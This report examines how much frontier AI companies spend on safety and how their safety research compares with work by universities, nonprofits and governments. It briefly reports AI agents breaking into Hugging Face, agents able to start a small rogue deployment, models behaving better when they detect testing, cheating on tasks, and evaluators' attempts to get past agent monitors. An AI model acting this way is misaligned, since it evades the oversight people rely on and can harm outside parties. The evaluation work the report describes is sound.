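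Ranking the two companies by these numbers would be a mistake because the numbers measure different things. Anthropic's 6% is the share of R&D compute used for safety, Chen's 5–10% is the amount shifted to safety, and the 20% is the extra compute that monitoring adds. Suppose a company has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 6 of them for safety. It then moves 5 units from training to monitoring risky work that runs on 25 units. The company could truthfully announce that safety gets 11% of its R&D compute, that it has shifted 5% to safety, or that monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for risky work. The last two figures would describe the same 5 units. OpenAI's two figures may overlap in the same way, so adding them together could count some chips twice.

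### What company filings disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose its costs. Anthropic filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and a public one on 26 October. The draft did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express, but it included a warning to investors that the returns on safety investments were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

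Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent another $8.95 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. TheZvi puts its staff at about 5,300 at the end of September. Even with that later headcount, the first-half spending comes to about $1.7 million per employee. Much of this money went to serving customers, but an estimate of safety spending based only on salaries could still be far too low.

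The lack of a safety figure doesn't prove the amount is small. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not to separate safety from the rest. A prospectus is also meant to attract investors, some of whom may see safety spending as money that could have gone into better products. TheZvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the prospectus is a poor guide to what Anthropic does.

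The accounts also leave out the cost of delay, which may be one of the largest. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, The Indian Express notes in its report on the public filing. According to the draft, the company needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. A delay of a few months could therefore cost it more than a year's salaries for its safety teams, but no safety research budget would include the lost revenue.

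According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic has also told investors that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer. This argument could make almost any of its spending look like safety spending. It has some merit, since researchers can't study how a highly capable model deceives people until someone has built one. But it would be absurd to count the whole cost of building the model as safety spending, because most companies that train models could do the same and claim that nearly all their spending goes to safety.

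The filing lists a $200 million commitment by Anthropic to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That research may help governments prepare for job losses, which are serious but not a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so it has no public prospectus yet, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). However, its 2025 accounts reached the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These figures don't show what OpenAI spent on safety.

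### Why estimates of safety budgets are guesses

Without disclosed figures, outsiders have to estimate a safety budget by multiplying several guesses. Anthropic is the easiest case because it has published both a safety share of R&D compute and the cost of its compute. It has not published the share of that cost that goes to R&D. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that share, assuming that the 6% safety share was typical of the first half of 2026.

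| Assumed R&D share of compute costs | Safety's share of compute costs | Safety compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% | about $215 million |
| 60% | 3.6% | about $320 million |
| 80% | 4.8% | about $430 million |

Salaries also have to be estimated. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic. If each costs the company $500,000 to $2 million a year, which is also an assumption, they add $30 million to $119 million for the half-year. The total could then be about $245 million to $550 million. The range would be wider still if it allowed for a different headcount or for the sample week in July having been unusual.

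Even the lowest of these estimates is a lot of money, but it is small next to Anthropic's other spending. The company's deals for chips, data centres and other computing capacity could cost as much as $807 billion over ten years, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. Some of the deals are conditional, so the final cost may be lower. Any single number for Anthropic's safety budget depends on assumptions about things the company hasn't disclosed. For other companies, an outsider would also have to guess the equivalent of Anthropic's 6%.

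### Whether cyber defence counts

These totals can depend heavily on whether they include large pledges such as the $1 billion OpenAI has committed to Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme. Cyber defence is relevant to catastrophic risk because a model that helps attackers will do less damage if defenders have already found and fixed the flaws in hospital systems or power grids. Cyber defence also gives some protection against AI agents that break into computers on their own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

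But most cyberattacks are attempts at theft, spying or extortion, and companies were paying to prevent them long before many people worried about losing control of AI. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on cybersecurity over five years and Google promised $10 billion. Few people would call those pledges work on catastrophic AI risk. Technology companies also sell cyber defence, so they may expect to earn back some of what they spend on it.

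It makes most sense to count only the part of Daybreak that protects critical systems from highly capable AI, and leave out ordinary security work. An outsider would need an itemised budget to do that. It would also help to know how much of the $1 billion is cash and how much, if any, is free use of OpenAI's models, which costs the company less than the list price. The $1 billion would equal about 3% of OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 if spent in one year, or about 0.6% a year if spread over five.

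### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI appear to have published no figure comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* covers the largest AI developers, though not Microsoft. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimates count the chips each developer uses, including rented ones, and combine research with serving customers. Even perfectly accurate estimates would therefore not show how much compute went to safety, or even to R&D.

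The four companies' accounts also contain little information about safety spending. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft report their total spending on research and development, but those totals include work on products such as advertising systems, headsets and office software. xAI's parent, SpaceX, has been listed only since June 2026. Its filings may include more about what xAI spends on chips, but SpaceX doesn't have to disclose how much of that goes to safety.

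When such companies do announce a large sum for "safety", the money is often for problems other than catastrophic AI risk. Mark Zuckerberg told US senators in January 2024 that Meta had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $20 billion in it since 2016. Most of that effort went into problems such as child exploitation, scams and terrorist propaganda on Facebook and Instagram, so the $20 billion can't be compared with the few hundred million dollars in the Anthropic table as a measure of spending on catastrophic AI risk.

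## Who publishes AI safety research

Published papers are easier to count than safety budgets, and most list where their authors work. Comparing the number from companies with the number from universities can therefore help test the third version of the complaint, that outsiders do most of the work. Three studies from 2024 to 2026 offer a starting point, though each defined safety papers differently.

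### Three companies, 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues reviewed the technical safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked for work on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. To find papers, they went through the three websites by hand and searched a preprint server for titles containing safety-related terms. They then assigned each of the 80 papers to the topic that fitted it best.

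| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or aims | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that would be safer from the start) | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a dangerous trait for study) | 1 |
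| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, out of a total that is 17 in the review's text and 19 in its table, perhaps because the researchers fixed an error in their code and didn't update the text. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting research on model organisms, safety by design and interactions between AI systems, because companies had little to gain from it.

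The search is the review's weakest step, because it missed any DeepMind paper whose title lacked the right terms and which the company's website didn't link to. In *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a discussion of the review on the online forum LessWrong, a reader said it had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. One of the researchers replied that neither search had found most of the missing papers, and that adding them for only one company would be inconsistent. But the review included Anthropic's informal "Circuit Updates", because Anthropic labeled them a paper on its website. The count of zero for interactions between AI systems is also misleading, because DeepMind had published "Melting Pot 2.0", a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate, but the title contained none of the search terms. The overall pattern of topics is therefore more reliable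 than any comparison between the companies.

The review is also out of date on control, where its count of zero no longer describes what companies do. By 2026 OpenAI had a team working on the control of AI agents, and Anthropic had monitors screening its agents' actions. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly dealt with control, by researchers outside the three companies, and they thought companies would take up the idea if outsiders showed that it was promising. Anthropic's own researchers pioneered the work on model organisms, but a count of papers gives no extra weight to work that came first.

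### Companies and universities compared

Delaney and colleagues' review included no research from outside AI companies, so it can't show who does most of the research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

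The sorting had two stages. A paper passed the first if its title or abstract contained any of about two dozen words, including "safety" and "alignment" but also "control", "testing" and "evaluation". Such words appear in many kinds of machine-learning papers, and roughly half the sample passed. A language model then judged those papers from their titles and abstracts and rejected about two-thirds of them, so it made most of the difficult decisions. A language model also put each safety paper into one of eight categories.

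Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. The table uses these divided counts, so its totals are smaller than 9,439 and 1,178.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Of these, on safety and reliability | 438 | 255 |
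| Citations of all generative-AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The universities wrote 63% of the safety papers in this sample and the companies wrote 37%. But safety made up a larger share of the companies' output, between 16% and 17%, compared with 12% at the universities. These numbers give little reason to think that companies avoid publishing safety research.

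The companies are much further ahead in citations. They published 30% of all the generative-AI papers but received 60% of the citations. On safety alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic, because company papers may be on more popular ones, and found that a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1% of papers.

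However, citation totals can depend on a few famous papers. The sample lacks the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative-AI research, which was 17,709, by almost three-quarters.

Company research leaned toward alignment and testing models before release, while work on bias and ethics came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with harms that appear once people are using a product, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and manipulation. They found the equivalent of 6 company papers and 16 university papers on behavior such as flattery and persuasion, and none on users becoming addicted or attached to chatbots.

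Strauss and colleagues regard this as serious neglect, and they have a good case for everyday harms. For catastrophic risk, the companies' focus on alignment and pre-release testing is less worrying, because those topics bear more directly on it than bias or bad financial advice. But the companies also published very little research on the safety of AI agents, and that gap does matter for catastrophic risk, as became clear when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

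The choice of institutions is the main weakness in using this sample to judge who does most of the work. It includes most of the leading Western developers but omits Oxford, Tsinghua and every nonprofit, so the 37% is almost certainly higher than companies' share of safety papers worldwide. The definition of safety is also broad enough to include privacy and bias, and its alignment category covers work that makes a model "functional, helpful, and harmless", so many of the 1,178 papers have little to do with catastrophic risk.

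### The safety share of each company's output

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure how much of each company's published research is about safety and whether the share is rising. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A language model estimated from each item's title alone how likely it was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if the safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a trend for each company.

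According to Finke, people who work on AI safety usually rank Anthropic as the company most committed to it, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a tie. Meta, Mistral and xAI rank lower, and the Chinese developers rank last. The top three companies' publications didn't fit this order well. The share of OpenAI's publications that were about safety was rising and looked much better than the company's reputation would suggest. Anthropic's share had fallen so steadily that someone judging the two companies only by their current output might rank them equal. Google DeepMind's share was improving slightly, but much of its work was on applications and experimental capabilities.

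Finke cautioned that indexed papers and posts on a company's front page are different kinds of publication, that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does, and that Anthropic's decline might only mean its product teams had begun to publish more. In the version posted on LessWrong, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke added that the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, and called the result an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful link to the real question.

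Readers there also noticed that Finke's program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety posts. One reader used a language model to help compile a list of more than a dozen missing posts. Several date from 2025, when Anthropic's safety share was supposedly low, so the omission could explain much of the decline. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

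The Future of Life Institute's list of safety papers gives a more familiar order, with Anthropic first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third. But the list only shows how many safety papers each company has published, and that number can rise even as safety becomes a smaller share of the company's research.

The most serious flaw in the method is that the safety share of publications could be far from the safety share of research, even with every post included and every title sorted correctly, because companies don't publish most of their work on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the other 90. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications and 10% of its research. If the company also has a large science division that publishes 60 papers on biology and weather, safety falls to 10%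 of publications, although its safety work hasn't changed. One of Finke's readers thought this had happened with Google DeepMind.

### Safety's share of all AI research

For a broader count, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a program to recognise safety articles in a very large collection of English-language academic work. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of all AI research.

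ETO's later figures suggest that safety makes up a slightly higher share of AI research, just under 3%. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical AI at nearly 200,000 articles, or about a tenth of all AI research in English, which implies a total of about 2 million AI articles.

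Even that probably overstates the work on catastrophic risk. ETO deliberately defines safety broadly and warns that its program sometimes picks up articles that don't belong. The German engineering firm Robert Bosch ranks eighth among companies for safety articles, ahead of Nvidia. Bosch is also one of the most prolific corporate publishers on self-driving technology and other autonomous systems, so the count probably includes a lot of research on preventing car crashes.

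Stanford HAI counted papers on responsible AI at six leading AI conferences. In 2025 the conferences accepted 1,521, up 19% from 2024, and 641 of those dealt with security and safety. Responsible AI made up about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences, roughly the same as in 2019. If security and safety made up the same share of responsible-AI papers there as across all six conferences, they would account for a little over 3% of all papers at the general conferences. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the other two conferences specialise in ethics and fairness.

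Stanford HAI and ETO find similar shares in quite different collections, although both cover much more than catastrophic risk. By this measure, universities have hardly made safety a priority either.

### Why paper counts mislead

Counting papers can understate a company's safety work, because some of that work stays private. Delaney and colleagues thought this especially likely for robustness research. Commercial caution has probably made the undercount worse. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published less generative-AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding papers to keep them from competitors. Safety researchers there told Finke that they find it harder to get permission to publish. Their accounts are second-hand evidence from a few people, but they are consistent with the fall in publications.

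Counts can also overstate the effort, and RLHF is again the clearest case. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, yearly preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the technique became standard practice. The 2025 figure is nearly three times the number of security and safety papers that Stanford HAI found that year at the six conferences it covers. A study that counts all RLHF papers as safety research will therefore report enormous growth, most of which has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Citation counts, in which companies lead, have the same problem, since many people who cite OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions presumably want to build a better chatbot.

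Joint papers are also hard to attribute. A paper might have ten authors, with the first author and eight others at Stanford and one at Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues would leave it out unless DeepMind's website listed it. Strauss and colleagues would credit DeepMind with a tenth of it. ETO would count it once for Stanford and once for Google. A company that often helps university researchers can therefore look either absent or very productive, depending on the rule.

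Joint papers are less common than one might expect, which limits the problem they cause. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" joint authorship between the companies and universities they studied. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found the same in AI preprints generally. It uses an index on which 1 means that academic and industry authors publish together as often as they would by chance. Typical values were about 0.33 to 0.47.

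Author lists don't show every link between universities and companies, though. Researchers move between the two, and a company may fund a study without appearing on the author list. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers with such funding are cited more and are more insular. If their authors tend to cite one another, some of the companies' influence comes from a close circle of researchers rather than the wider field's judgment.

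### Whether outsiders do most of the research

ETO's figures are the best available test of whether outsiders publish most of the research, because they cover institutions worldwide. The table shows some of the universities and companies that publish the most. An article counts for an institution if at least one author works there.

| Institution | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
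|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 59.0 |
| Meta | 124 | 70.5 |

The ten most prolific companies published 1,787 articles, or about 3% of the 56,000, even counting their joint papers twice. The rest come from universities, government institutes, nonprofits, smaller companies and authors whose employer isn't recorded. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten, but ETO may be missing much of their work, since both publish a lot on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research. When they added papers from the companies' websites, they still counted only about 60 generative-AI papers each for Anthropic and OpenAI over five years.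 Counting all of these as safety papers would barely change the 3%.

The third version of the complaint is true by a wide margin if it is about the number of papers, but much weaker if it is about influence. A third of Google's safety articles are among the field's most-cited 10%, compared with about a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's. But IBM, Amazon and Meta all have fewer citations per article than Carnegie Mellon or Berkeley. The advantage is mainly Google's and, in the smaller sample that Strauss and colleagues used, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. These companies train frontier models, and their researchers can run experiments that few universities could afford.

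None of these counts separates out research on catastrophic risk for both companies and outsiders, so the balance in that research could be different. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers from companies, but there is no matching count for everyone else. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant guessed that outsiders had published more than 90 papers on unlearning alone in the same period, and another thought that research outside the companies had probably done more for safety overall. These are the opinions of people who follow the field, and nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure progress.

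Even a complete count of papers would leave out the work of applying the research. A method invented at a university won't make a frontier model safer until the company that trains the model applies it, and the engineers who do that may never write a paper about it.

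## Safety work in nonprofits, universities and government institutes

Outsiders did nearly all the early work on catastrophic AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to his work. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and harms everyone in pursuing that goal. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005. Most academics avoided the subject and until quite recently dismissed it as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer.

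Small groups could do the early work because it needed hardly any equipment. MIRI specialised in "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal goal-seeking system would reason. A few people can study this at a whiteboard. Universities could also keep up with work on real models for a while, because less than a decade ago training a language model took only a handful of graphics chips. As models grew, safety research increasingly depended on computers that only companies could afford. In 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute closed and MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy.

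### How many people work outside the companies

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* is the most detailed public count of people now working on AI safety. In September 2025 he estimated that 604 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety at 67 organisations, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy at 49. His 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated about 300 and 100 respectively. For the 2025 count, he found organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each.

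McAleese calculated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. These rates are unreliable because his model gives each organisation its 2025 size for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese agreed that the resulting total for 2015, about 50 people, was too high, which would mean that the true growth was faster. But he also included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, so part of the increase between the two counts comes from a wider search.

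Frontier companies make up a small part of his list. He counts 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together these 90 are 15% of the technical field. He also lists 10 non-technical people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, about 4% of the non-technical total.

The company figures are probably too low. McAleese tried to count only teams that worked full time on technical safety, and Glass.ai's broader search found 119 safety staff at Anthropic six months later. He also missed people outside the companies. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that the centre had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 on the list. The researcher also said the list left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. McAleese accepted that he had counted people at AI safety organisations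 as a proxy for the field.

The table shows how much these omissions matter. The second row replaces McAleese's figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Glass.ai's 373, which also covers xAI, and keeps his count of 5 people at Meta. The last column assumes that he undercounted every outside group as badly as he did the Berkeley centre.

| Frontier companies' share of technical safety staff | 514 people outside | 925 people outside |
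|---|---|---|
| 90 people at companies (McAleese) | 15% | 9% |
| 378 people at companies (mostly Glass.ai) | 42% | 29% |

Outsiders are the majority in all four cases. Even on the lower figure for outsiders, the companies would need more than 514 people to outnumber them. That is over a third more than Glass.ai estimated from its broad search, but the companies may have that many, since three of them called the estimate too low. Outsiders therefore probably still do most of the work if it is measured by headcount, but by a much smaller margin than in published papers.

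Some of the outside figures are also too high. Readers of the 2022 count said CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, had well under 10 safety-focused researchers, yet the 2025 list gives it 20. By contrast, the film *The AI Doc* claims fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety while more than 20,000 work on building human-level AI, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A total that low would require a much narrower definition of safety than McAleese's.

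McAleese doesn't seem to have published an update in 2026. Another year of 21% growth would have brought the technical field to about 730 people by September.

### Independent evaluators

Evaluators test companies' models and, increasingly, the precautions companies take with them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Apollo Research looks for covert and deceptive behavior in models, and SecureBio tests what they can do in biology. In 2026 METR began to attack companies' internal defences. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities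 both times, according to METR's *Updates*.

The most ambitious outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside the companies had the means to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change within months.

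No company is likely to publish a comparison of itself with three rivals' secret systems, so outsiders are much better placed to do this work. But an evaluator can't repair a model or stop its release, and its results may not hold outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very hard to learn much about other settings from test results. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Mallen nevertheless saw fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

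### Research nonprofits and universities

Other nonprofits develop new methods or propose rules. McAleese lists ten people at Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that might be misaligned, and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works on policy. Such groups can pursue ideas that won't improve any product, and can criticise a company without its permission.

University groups account for about 130 of the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's count. The largest, at Stanford, has 20. Universities easily attract students to the subject, which Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. The slow pace of university research is a bigger difficulty, because a PhD can take six years and a study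 of a particular model may be out of date long before then.

In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should judge the quality of research, track where data and results came from, and act as a counterweight to private interests, rather than compete with companies at the frontier. This role would suit safety research, because checking a company's claim about a model is often cheaper than building the model. But a university can check a claim only if it can examine the model, and Chesterman and Loy warn that secrecy makes claims about closed models increasingly hard to verify.

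### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest outside body on McAleese's lists, with 50 technical FTEs and another 25 in governance. He lists 50 FTEs for the European AI Office and 10 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Budget figures are less reliable. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, puts the British institute's budget at £50 million a year and the American one's early budget at $10 million. It lists only about 30 technical staff at the British institute, well below McAleese's figure, so its budget figure may be old too.

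A government can also delay a model's release, which no nonprofit can do. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the decision reportedly came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, not from CAISI. The delay was partly meant to give the government time to finish its testing framework. Testing and the power to act on the results therefore belonged to different parts of the government, and neither relied on settled rules about what makes a model safe enough.

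### Access, compute and staff

Outside researchers need access to frontier models early enough for their work to make a difference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a developer that used nine outside testers before a release. None had continuous access for more than three weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

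SecureBio had even less time with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It agreed to test for five business days and narrowed what it would examine, but got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed these limits, which helps readers judge its results but doesn't make up for the lost time. Evaluators also work under contract to the companies, and no independent regulator checks that test environments are secure, as The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out.

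Compute is the second constraint. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer. Chesterman and Loy note that in 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone. Public facilities such as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer narrow the gap a little. Much safety research can be done without training a frontier model, but it still requires many experiments on a strong one. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a very large sum for a nonprofit. The lowest estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute in the first half of that year is about $215 million, three times as much, excluding salaries.

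Companies can also outbid everyone else for staff. In mid-2026 the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic jobs for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and two philosophy professors joined DeepMind. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. Access to unreleased systems may attract people even more than pay does. Barnes explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs staff who understand companies' increasingly complex safety arguments, and that such people could work at the companies instead. In 2026 METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had the money.

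A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a frontier company may get more safety work done there, with better models and more compute. But the public loses someone who could have contradicted the company, which is a serious loss when only a few hundred people know enough to do so.

### What the companies give to outsiders

Technology companies fund some outside researchers through grants. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million for independent research. Philanthropists provided some of the money. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million in February 2026.

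These grants matter to their recipients but cost the companies very little. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute and infrastructure. The full amount announced for the AI Safety Fund would have covered about five hours of that spending. The comparison is a little unfair because the companies were much smaller in 2023, but the grants don't seem to have grown nearly as fast as the companies have.

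Companies also provide free access to their models. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said companies had given METR compute credits but METR had no formal arrangement to evaluate new models before release. These gifts are hard to value because they cost the company less than the nonprofit would otherwise have to pay.

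Some outside organizations also do paid work for companies. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists engagements with Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including developing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI, though it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. A contract like this differs from a grant because the company decides what work is done, but the result can still be useful to everyone.

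### Embedded evaluators

After their chief executives promised employee-level access, the two companies agreed in autumn 2026 to let some evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, though it isn't clear how much of that will go to evaluation.

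Accenture was an odd choice for an independent evaluator. NPR found that it already had a joint business group with Anthropic to encourage other companies to use Anthropic's AI, and that the press releases about the new partnership didn't mention this possible conflict of interest. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, evaluators argued that anyone embedded in a company should do no other major business with it.

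Anthropic's agreement with METR is more convincing. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels investigate one narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish.

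OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's agreements with METR and SecureBio, using details from Reuters and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
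| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
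| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

With such access, Apollo will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behavior, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. An outsider with only the finished model could investigate the second claim but would struggle with the other three, which require training data and internal records.

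The terms still give OpenAI a good deal of control. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If neither happens, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers about the monitor.

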